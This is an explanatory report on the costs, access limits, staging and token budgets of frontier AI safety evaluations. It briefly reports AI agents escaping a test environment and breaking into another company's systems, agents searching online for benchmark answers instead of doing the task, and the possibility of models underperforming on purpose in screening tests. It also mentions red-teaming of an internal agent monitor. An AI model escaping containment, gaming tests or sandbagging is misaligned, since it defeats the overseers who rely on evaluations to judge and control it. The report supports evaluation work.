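# Funding Safety Evaluations of Frontier AI Models: Costs, Triggers and Staged Allocation

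## What does a safety evaluation use up, and what does it mean to fund one in stages?

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to behave dangerously, or whether its safeguards work. Most of this testing concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the boundary at one year behind the state of the art. The tests focus on severe dangers, chiefly help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and models that carry out AI research on their own.

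Safety evaluation is a young practice. Britain's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, defined evaluations as "assessing the capabilities of an advanced AI system using a range of different techniques". Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates the change of name, describes the science as too immature for an independent evaluator to certify a model as safe. An evaluation provides evidence for deciding whether to release the model, with what safeguards, and whether to test it further.

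Further testing costs money, and nobody can afford to run every test on every model. The cheapest tests take days, and the most demanding ones occupy people in laboratories for weeks. For example, a company's new model might score much higher than expected on a cheap biology quiz. Someone must then decide whether to pay for a laboratory study in which untrained people attempt real bench work with the model's help.

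### From a quiz to a report

The quiz is a screening evaluation, a cheap, quick test given to every model to decide whether it needs closer study. The AI Security Institute's own biology set covers general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory technique, and other language models mark the answers using expert-written rubrics. In 2024 the institute first tested a model that beat biology PhD holders on these questions, and frontier models now score far higher than the PhD holders. Because a score above expert level no longer sets a model apart, "unexpectedly high" has to mean a jump over earlier models.

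The next kind of evaluation is the agent task, in which the model works through a problem of many steps inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, a prompting procedure and some error handling. In cybersecurity the usual format is "capture the flag", where the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. In biology the task may be to write working instructions for a laboratory robot. A computer can still do the scoring, but people have to build the scaffold and experiment with prompts, tools and fine-tuning to bring out the model's full capability. Evaluators call this work elicitation.

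Human experts then test the model themselves, which is known as red-teaming. AISI's specialists either take it through the defined steps of a scenario or give it a broad goal and see how far it gets. They learn about fewer things than they would from a quiz, but in more depth, and they usually try each scenario only once.

The last and most resource-intensive kind of test is the human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. These studies vary greatly in size. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which groups of 8 to 10 contracted participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, the other also had Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte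 graded the plans. It lists no such trial for six other developers.

That was a paper exercise, but the study our invented company is considering would look more like Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which put 153 people with minimal laboratory experience at the bench for eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the frontier models of mid-2025. The models gave no statistically significant advantage in completing all the core tasks needed to synthesise a virus, though the group that had them did better at 16 of 17 steps. Those models are now old, so the result is a poor guide to how much a current one would help a novice, but the study still shows what laboratory work of this kind requires.

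An evaluation ends with a written report, which a developer usually publishes as a "system card" for its own models. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, covers virology tasks, two uplift trials, expert red-teaming, further red-teaming with a US government body and automated computational biology tasks. The conclusion drawn from all this work is very short. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that it treats a later model, Claude Opus 5, as able to help with the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons but not of novel ones, and it kept the level of protection it had applied to an earlier model.

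AISI groups these methods into three tiers. The first, automated testing, takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are concerning or surprising, a second tier of manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming takes another one to two weeks. A third tier, with full red-teaming and possibly a human study, can take several weeks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of its members' practice, describes a similar progression from comparisons with earlier models to simulations of a whole attack. It adds that real assessments are less orderly, with different tests running in parallel or repeating.

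### Five things an evaluation uses up

Every rung of that ladder uses money, skilled staff, compute (computing power), access to the model and calendar time. Money covers wages, participants, laboratory space and computing bills, but it can only partly buy the other four.

A safety evaluation uses up specialists' time. The laboratory study needs biologists who can design a harmless task that still resembles the dangerous one, people who know how to run a trial, and engineers who can draw out the model's full ability. Brundage and colleagues observe that most governments struggle to build and keep this expertise at scale. Some of the people needed work for the developer. AISI asks for regular technical discussions with the company's testing team, and an outside funder cannot buy more of that team's time.

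Compute is easier to buy. Evaluators often express it as a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write on a task. But outsiders mostly test unreleased models through an interface the developer controls, so even a well-funded evaluator needs the developer to allow its queries.

Access is where a large budget helps least. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths:

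- Black-box access lets evaluators send queries and read the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each next word, and some fine-tuning.
- White-box access opens the internals fully.

Depth of access is separate from whether evaluators get a "helpful-only" version, one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. This matters a great deal in our virology example, because a model that refuses to answer a question may still know the answer. Developers have reasons to limit access. Competitors could use word probabilities to infer a model's size and architecture, and a leaked method for defeating safeguards would help attackers. Supervising outsiders also takes time that employees may not have. Charnock and colleagues think technical, legal and physical precautions can probably handle these problems,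 but the developer has to take them.

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how tight the limits can be. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they gave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A bigger grant might have paid for more investigators, but it would not have given them access to the model.

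Evaluations also use up calendar time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, yet the external evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had about a week. Developers run short of time too, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card has a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". An eight-week laboratory study would take longer than either period. Unless the developer delays the release, such a study has to use an earlier model or finish after the new one is public.

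An evaluator who is short of one resource can sometimes make up for it with another. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out an audit under many combinations of access, number of queries and probe size. For each combination they kept the best score any probe design achieved, then drew level curves through the combinations that scored equally well. Where a curve connects a combination of much access and little compute to one of little access and much compute, an evaluator can substitute one resource for the other at the rate the curve shows. Adding more of a resource does not improve the score where the curve runs parallel to that resource's axis.

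The rate depended on the question. Data and compute mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Access was decisive for catching a developer that passes off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. For detecting lies by language models, the first step of access to the model's internals mattered most, and extra queries and compute helped modestly. None of these audits tested for dangerous capabilities, most of the audited models were tiny, and "compute" meant the size of the auditor's probe, so the numbers don't apply to a biology test of a frontier model. But funders probably still need to know which question the evaluators are trying to answer before offering more money in place of access.

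### Who does the testing

Developers do much of the safety evaluation themselves. They have access to the model, its internals and the people who built it, and most keep their assessment team separate from the team that develops the model. But they also want to release the model, and Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early.

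The second group is government institutes. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and an annual public budget, and it tests leading models before release by arrangement with the companies. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took part in red-teaming Opus 4.6. State evaluators can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and attackers, which a private tester would find hard to get at any price.

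Non-profit and commercial organisations also test models, and anyone outside the company under test counts as a third-party evaluator. In March 2026 a staff member from METR, a non-profit, spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found previously unknown vulnerabilities. Scale AI, a commercial company, announced a partnership with CAISI's predecessor to develop new tests. Most third parties get no more than black-box access, and they depend on the developer's goodwill for that access and sometimes for their funding.

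### Paying in parts, and paying on a condition

In the quiz score example, whoever holds the budget could pay for the laboratory study at once, refuse, or choose one of two options in between.

Under staged allocation, the funder releases resources in parts and reviews the results of each part before releasing the next. The company's new model would get agent tasks first, then perhaps two weeks of red-teaming, and the laboratory study only if both gave reason for it. Under conditional allocation, the funder sets aside money for the laboratory study in advance and writes down the condition that will release it, for instance a quiz score ten points above the best earlier model. Staging relies on a reviewer's judgement at every step, so it can take account of things nobody foresaw, but the reviewer can also hesitate or give way to pressure. A written condition allows a faster decision that is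 harder to dispute, but the decision will be wrong if the funder chose the threshold badly. A scheme may well use both methods.

Funding will not do much good if there is nobody to spend it on when it arrives. Standing capacity means the staff, tools and compute that a funder pays for whether or not a particular model needs them. AISI designs and reviews its experiments, and even drafts its reports, before a model arrives, which only a permanent team can do. Surge capacity means extra people or machines for a limited time, such as the outside specialists whom developers contract for complex assessments. A laboratory study would need standing capacity to write and test a protocol before there is any alarm, and surge capacity to supply contractors and participants for the weeks it runs.

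The ten-point jump in the example is a trigger, meaning an observed event or score that sets off further evaluation. A capability threshold, by contrast, is a level of ability at which a developer or authority has said that further action is required. A typical threshold in biology is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use a weapon. No quiz score can show that a model has reached that level, but a score can show that the question is worth investigating, so the trigger can be set well below the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers also fix in advance a performance gain or a period of time that sets off a fuller assessment, however far the model appears to be from the threshold. A funder who waited for signs that the model had crossed the threshold would pay for the study too late to act on its result.

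### Somebody has to pay for the first test

The difficulty with all these arrangements is that someone has to pay for a first evaluation before there is any evidence that a model needs more, because that evidence must itself come from an evaluation.

Funding for the automated tier affects what it can find. The AI Security Institute (AISI) rates its own automated tier as low in accuracy and has little confidence that it reveals the most a model can do. If the new model had scored poorly on the quiz, it might know little biology, but it might also have refused half the questions, been given clumsy prompts or underperformed on purpose. Funders couldn't tell which from the score alone. Because a low score doesn't trigger the laboratory funding, nobody would find out. AISI says it is an open scientific question how far results from a cheap tier can stand in for those from a more expensive one.

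The error can go the other way too. Participants in Active Site's study had access to models that did well on written biology tests, yet the laboratory results were still ambiguous. Developers may choose to send too many models on for closer study because they think missing a danger is worse than running an unnecessary test. That is sensible when the next step is a week of red-teaming, but much harder to sustain when it is eight weeks in a laboratory with 153 people.

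Human studies also help evaluators interpret quiz scores. By comparing people working with and without a model, evaluators learn what level of model ability should worry them, and they can then watch for that level with cheap automated tests. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically, without tying them to a particular release. Some of the most expensive work therefore has to be done before any trigger is met, because evaluators need the results to decide where to set the trigger.

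## What do evaluations cost, and why is the bill rising?

Published prices for tests range from 12 cents, for running a cheap model on 338 scientific programming problems, to $1.9 million, for Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices. Most of the money goes to computing at the lower end of the range and to people at the upper end.

### The price of the computing

In Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study evaluation methods, gathered prices for more than a dozen tests. The largest comparison on its list is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026). *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has since reported costs for a newer model. These tests measure general ability, not danger, but many of them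 involve long agent tasks with tools, as cyberattack evaluations do, so their prices are a fair guide to the computing costs of safety evaluations.

| What was run | What the price covers | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a broad collection of question sets | One model, 42 kinds of task | $85 to $10,926 | Hugging Face |
| GAIA, questions that need web search and several steps of reasoning | One agent, the whole set | $7.80 to $2,829 | Hugging Face |
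| PaperBench, replication of research papers | One agent, 20 papers | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| FrontierMath Erdős, official run | One model, one attempt at each of 68 unsolved problems | About $20,000 | Epoch AI |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 benchmarks, 21,730 attempts | About $40,000 | Kapoor and colleagues |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | One model, several attempts at most problems | Over $220,000 | Epoch AI |

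The leaderboard's $40,000 works out at less than two dollars per attempt. It paid for a like-for-like comparison in web browsing, coding, science and customer service, with every attempt logged and priced in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues left out cybersecurity because those tests were hard to fit into their system. The cost per attempt varied widely, since in September 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents.

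PaperBench costs more because its tasks take longer. The agent has to reproduce each paper from scratch, which took about $400 of model use per paper with OpenAI's o1, plus 12 hours on a graphics processor. A cheaper version, at about $4,200 for the full set of papers, saves money by asking only for the code and never running it, so it doesn't check whether the agent can reproduce the results.

When a test is so hard that models nearly always fail, most attempts can use up their whole budget. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI took 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026, and gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any. It solved two, for $218 and $247, and every other attempt used up its budget. Astra solved three more when Epoch AI made further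 attempts with more money and different agent set-ups.

The successful attempts cost only $47 to $1,384 each, so nearly all of the $220,000 went on failures. Safety evaluators should expect the same pattern. A reassuring result is likely to cost more, because a model that lacks the dangerous capability will keep trying until the money runs out, while one that has it may show it early and stop. Each of the three extra problems cost at least $363 to solve, so the official limit would have cut off every one of those solutions.

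### Why a quiz shrinks and an agent test doesn't

Evaluators can make some tests much cheaper by running only part of them. Running HELM on 30 models cost roughly $100,000 in 2022. Hugging Face describes later work by Perlitz and colleagues that produced nearly the same ranking with a hundredth, or even a two-hundredth, of the computing. Another group cut MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 and could still estimate a model's full score to within about 2%.

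This works because most questions in a large quiz are redundant. Questions that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, don't help to rank the models. Many of the rest separate the same strong models from the same weak ones. To shorten MMLU, researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Researchers can use those estimates to pick a few questions that represent the thousands they leave out.

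Agent tests start with far fewer tasks, and each is a long chain of steps whose outcome can vary between attempts. If evaluators drop most of the tasks, chance has more influence on the ranking, and each remaining task still requires a full attempt. The best method in the survey keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, which cuts the bill by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The survey found no general way to cut the bill for tests in which the agent has to train a new model.

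Even these savings may not carry over to safety work. The researchers tested whether the shortened test still ranked models in the same order, but a safety evaluator wants to know whether a model can do a particular thing. A filter that drops tasks almost no agent has passed removes the tasks on which a new dangerous ability would probably appear first.

One of the methods for HELM does transfer, at least in outline. It runs a small, cheap version of the test on every model and the full version only on those that score near the top. This is staged allocation within a single benchmark, and it works there because results on the cheap version predict results on the full one well.

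### Repeats, scaffolds and graders

Most of the prices in the table are for a single run, which can be badly misleading for agents. On a customer service test in the survey, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs. Eight runs would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of one agent's PaperBench result from $9,500 to more than $75,000.

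Evaluators need to repeat tasks both to judge whether an agent is reliable enough to trust with customers, where it should succeed every time, and to assess the risk from an attacker, who may need only one success and can try again after a failure. Astra proved one of the Erdős problems in one attempt out of three, so an evaluator who had paid for a single attempt would probably have concluded that it couldn't prove it.

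The choice of scaffold can affect the cost even more than the number of runs. Hugging Face cites a $22,000 study of agent configurations in which the most expensive way of running identical tasks cost 33 times as much as the cheapest. Spending more does not reliably improve the result. The GAIA run that cost over $2,800 scored 28.5%, while another agent scored 57.6% for $1,686. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort, which makes a model use more tokens before it answers, lowered accuracy in most of their runs. An evaluator who wants to see the most a model can do therefore has to pay to try several set-ups, including some that turn out badly.

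Some of the money goes to runs whose results have to be thrown out. After an expensive set of runs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that one scaffold had leaked test data to the agent, and they had to discard the results. They found the leak by having a language model read the logs, and in the same way found that some agents had looked for the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task. Reading the logs takes more tokens and staff time, but without it the evaluator may be paying for an invalid score.

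Grading adds to the cost. PaperBench has 8,316 grading criteria, and an AI grader based on OpenAI's small o3-mini model applies them for $66 a paper. Using the larger o1 instead would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 for the set, twice the cost of the agent's own attempts.

Evaluators can avoid this problem in mathematics. Epoch AI accepts a solution only as a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so marking costs almost nothing. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, contrast this with the First Proof project, which needed thirty expert referees to review 39 submissions and would have to repeat the work for every new system. But writing proofs in Lean makes each attempt more expensive. An OpenAI model's 18-page proof of a different Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines to write out in Lean, and a model with a correct idea can use up its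 budget before it finishes formalising the proof. Tests of dangerous capabilities can rarely be marked this way, so evaluators will mostly go on choosing between AI graders and experts.

Part of the total cost comes from duplicate work. Hugging Face points out that a developer, an academic group and an auditor may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, because each publishes a score but not the transcripts. If evaluators shared their transcripts, the next one could spend the money on something new. But a full transcript from a test of dangerous capabilities may contain the information the evaluator is trying to keep from attackers.

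### Paying people to write the test and to take it

Question-based benchmarks are cheap to run but can be expensive to write. In a post for METR (2026), one of the people who ran the laboratory trial compared its $1.9 million cost with the costs of two leading biology benchmarks. He estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks experts' troubleshooting questions, and gave $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology research. By those figures, LAB-Bench cost $1 million more than the eight-week laboratory trial.

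Evaluators can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but it can help to rule out danger only while models do worse than experts. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. Most of the biology benchmarks stopped being useful for ruling out danger within months, so a benchmark's cost per useful year is much closer to a trial's than it first appears.

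People also have to take the tests, so that evaluators know what a model's score means. METR measures software agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, known as human baselines, which took 2,529 hours in all. The baselines covered 148 of 169 tasks, and the researchers estimated times for the other 21. One of the paper's co-authors, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the baselines cost over $150,000, not including software and payments to task writers. He added that the team had made about as few tasks as it could because good ones were so expensive.

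Much of that time gave METR no usable measurement. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and only successful attempts count towards a task's length. The *Notes*, written by a task contributor, argue that this makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because people gave up or, more often, had to stop at eight hours. Estimated lengths have problems too. Contributors and their testers earned more if they reported more hours, and METR's data listed the easy version of that contributor's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. However, the overall trend hardly changed when he left out every estimated task.

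Human baselines cost more as models become more capable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR pays people at least $50 an hour to attempt its tasks, so one attempt at a task of 160 hours, or four working weeks, would cost at least $8,000. If half of such attempts failed, each usable completion time would cost about $16,000. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for a month.

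Without those longer tasks, the measurements become imprecise. METR's hardest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of them in February 2026. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. A METR staff member told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. In a progress report that month, METR (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could solve almost all of them.

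### What $1.9 million bought in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes Active Site's trial in full. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions, each person worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

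The participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, funded the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

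Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

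That range is wide because so few participants completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues sized the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would do so. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A bigger trial would have been more likely to detect an effect. This one cost about $12,400 per participant, but METR's post describes most of the costs as fixed, so each additional participant should cost less.

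I would not conclude from this that the money was wasted.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. According to METR's post, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. It also gave later trials a figure for what novices can do unaided, which experts had disagreed about. A cheaper computer-based study would have suggested the opposite. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on biology tasks done on a computer.

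The evidence still aged quickly. The trial began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and companies launched four new frontier models while it ran. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. The paper came out the following February, the same month as Claude Opus 4.6. On METR's measure, the length of software tasks a leading model could complete had grown from about 3 hours to about 12 over the previous six months, though the second figure is very uncertain. Laboratory skill may not improve at the same pace as programming, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Still, Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst case.

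METR's post proposes running such trials about every six months, which would cost $3.8 million a year at the same price per trial. The post treats staffing as a bigger obstacle than money, because this trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work and few others know how to run one. Testing whether AI helps expert teams would be even more difficult, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

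### Cheaper tokens, longer tasks

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten every year. Evaluators would therefore pay less if they only repeated last year's test at last year's level of performance.

But evaluators want to test the newest models, and on tasks hard enough to find their limits. Many coding benchmarks allow $1 to $10 of computing per task. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a newer one, MirrorCode, in which a model has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. A single run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured, it would take roughly two and a half to three and a half years for the price of the same performance to fall to $10. For its MirrorCode leaderboard, Epoch AI gives each model three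 attempts at each of 30 tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

So at the frontier, token use per task has risen faster than prices have fallen, while tests that stay the same have become cheaper to run. Redwood Research accepts that the cost per task has risen sharply but attributes this to longer tasks. It estimates that on the longest tasks a frontier model can complete half the time, the model costs about 3% as much as a person doing the same work, and that this share has not grown. That helps a business that wants to replace the person, but an evaluator often has to pay for both. On a 160-hour task at METR's minimum rate, one attempt by a programmer would cost $8,000 and each attempt by the model, at 3%, about $240. Cheaper tokens would not reduce the programmer's fee.

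## How can evaluators tell a weak model from an underfunded test?

An agent gets the same failing score whether the model can't do the task or the evaluator stopped the attempt too early. Long attempts cost the most, so an evaluator short of money will be tempted to cut them off, and a dangerous model could then look harmless.

### A score for every budget

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* presented evidence that tests with ordinary token budgets miss a good deal of what frontier models can do. The researchers gave agents much more compute than usual and tracked their scores as the token budget grew. They argue that a model's capability is a curve over compute, and that if the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

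Evaluators can use the same set of runs to measure success rates at different token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) set one high limit and recorded how many tokens each agent had used when it first reached its best score. A run that solves its task after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at any smaller budget and as a success at 12 million or more. Averaging these results across all runs gives the success rate at any budget up to the limit.

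They ran each task five times. When an agent's working memory filled up, software replaced the older material with a summary. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half the runs of the main experiment they learned whether each answer was right. AISI's cyber agents always learned when they had succeeded, which is realistic because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

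Agents solved about 8% of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens.

The budget also changes estimates of a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the current frontier, AISI estimates a cyber time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. An evaluator who used only the smaller budget would underestimate both how capable the models are and how fast they are improving.

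Telling a weak model from an underfunded test is a recent problem. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* compared models from before November 2025 with models from that month, using private tests from AISI and Irregular, an AI security company. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Earlier models had tended to lose track of the task or fail to recover from mistakes, so extra budget mostly led to more failure. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was typical in the field.

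Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate in AISI's tests. Going from 2.5 to 50 million tokens is a 20-fold increase, so if the pattern continued, another gain of the same size would take 1 billion tokens per attempt. AISI warns that it ran too few repeats to estimate success rates precisely and couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

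### Where more tokens don't help

HealthBench, a test of medical conversations marked against rubrics written by physicians, is the clearest exception. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from a typical 16,000 tokens to 10 million, the average score rose by 0.3 points. All six models' scores levelled off within the typical budget. According to AISI, compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit, and a model giving medical advice has little to check its answers against.

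On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, extra tokens also added little, but here the reason is that evaluators already use large budgets. Going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 percentage points. AISI's July post reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks, but that is for an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On FrontierMath, where 1 million tokens is common, a tenfold increase added nearly 12 points, although this figure is very uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems.

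Evaluators can also use more compute to run several separate attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the full HealthBench budget among ten shorter runs and counted the best one, the share of conversations with an above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%. But this gain depends on knowing which answer is best. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organise scattered information, picking the best of three runs with the help of the reference answer added 4.5 points to the mean score, while a majority vote among the same runs added half a point. Counting the best of several attempts is therefore a fair test of what a hacker could do with a model, but a poor test of what a novice in a laboratory could do, because the novice can't tell a good protocol from a bad one.

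Evaluators can also check how the failed runs ended. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, a separate model ended a run once the agent had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs without feedback ended this way, so the agents had stopped producing new answers before they ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, more than a third of the failed runs used up the whole budget, so some of them might have succeeded with a larger one.

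The level at which a curve flattens matters too. Two of the five models tested on The Last Ones stopped improving before the 100-million-token limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the end of its ability early in the attack, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of it. A curve that flattens at a low score is the best evidence that a model is weak, but that evidence applies only to the scaffold and tools the evaluator used. Better prompts or a version of the model that doesn't refuse could still raise the whole curve.

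### Why a fixed budget cuts off the hardest tasks first

Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI compared human time with token use on 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, counting the fewest tokens any model used in a successful run as what the task requires. The relationship is a power law with an exponent that AISI puts at roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes people ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

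Suppose a one-hour task needs at least 1 million tokens, and a ten-hour task needs at least 5 to 10 million. If the evaluator allows 2.5 million tokens per task, the agent has more than the minimum for the one-hour task but can't finish the ten-hour one, however capable the model is. The evaluator sees success on short tasks and failure on long ones, which is the same pattern a weak model would produce.

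Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that much of what people call inference scaling is longer tasks taking more work. Redwood counts it as a different phenomenon only when returns level off and the agent needs more and more compute for each further gain. Evaluators should therefore set the compute budget for each task according to how long it takes a person, because using the same limit for every task gives the longest ones the least compute relative to the work they require.

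The power law can't set those budgets precisely, because there is a lot of variation around the trend, AISI has checked it in only two fields, and the data can't include tasks that no model has solved. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These figures rise faster than an exponent of 1 would allow, since an hour is only 60 times as long as a minute, so they are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

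Models are limited by more than their budget. When agents were given 20 times as many tokens, AISI's estimate of the frontier time horizon grew sevenfold, from 2 hours to 14. If budget were the only limit, the length of tasks they could complete should have grown at least 20-fold.

### Deciding when to stop

An evaluator wants the smallest budget at which adding compute no longer extends what the model can solve. AISI calls this the minimum informative budget and is still working out how to define it in practice. It checks whether the model's "reach" has stopped growing. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if the model solves it in at least two of five independent runs, so a single lucky success isn't enough.

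They also offer a numerical test for whether a curve has flattened. It takes the gain in score over the last doubling of the budget and converts it into a rate per tenfold increase:

growth at the limit = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The curve counts as having levelled off if the score is rising by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, that means a rise of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. In a test of 100 tasks with five runs each, only one of the 500 runs can succeed late, meaning during that last doubling. With one run per task, a single late success exceeds the limit. Staying under the limit with so few runs doesn't prove much either, because no late successes in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

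All ten models that AISI tested on its capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens by this measure. The minimum informative budget for those tasks is therefore higher than 50 million, and there may not be a practical one. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents, points out that a score "at the plateau" is meaningless if scores never plateau. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems up to 100 million tokens and found them still improving on all four benchmarks, although past a certain point a longer run was no better than fresh attempts.

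MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* is more encouraging for anyone with a limited budget. It reports that performance eventually levels off for models from every release period, but that the largest useful budget grows over time. If that is right, minimum informative budgets exist, but evaluators have to find them again for each generation of models.

A workable stopping rule would be to raise the budget in steps and count the tasks the agent solves for the first time at each step. The evaluator would stop when a step yields no newly solved tasks and most of the remaining failures are runs in which the agent gave up or repeated itself. If the money runs out first, the evaluator would publish the score as a lower bound and state the budget.

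Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, almost no attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again as more of the money goes to runs that are already bound to fail. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget at which the cost per success is lowest.

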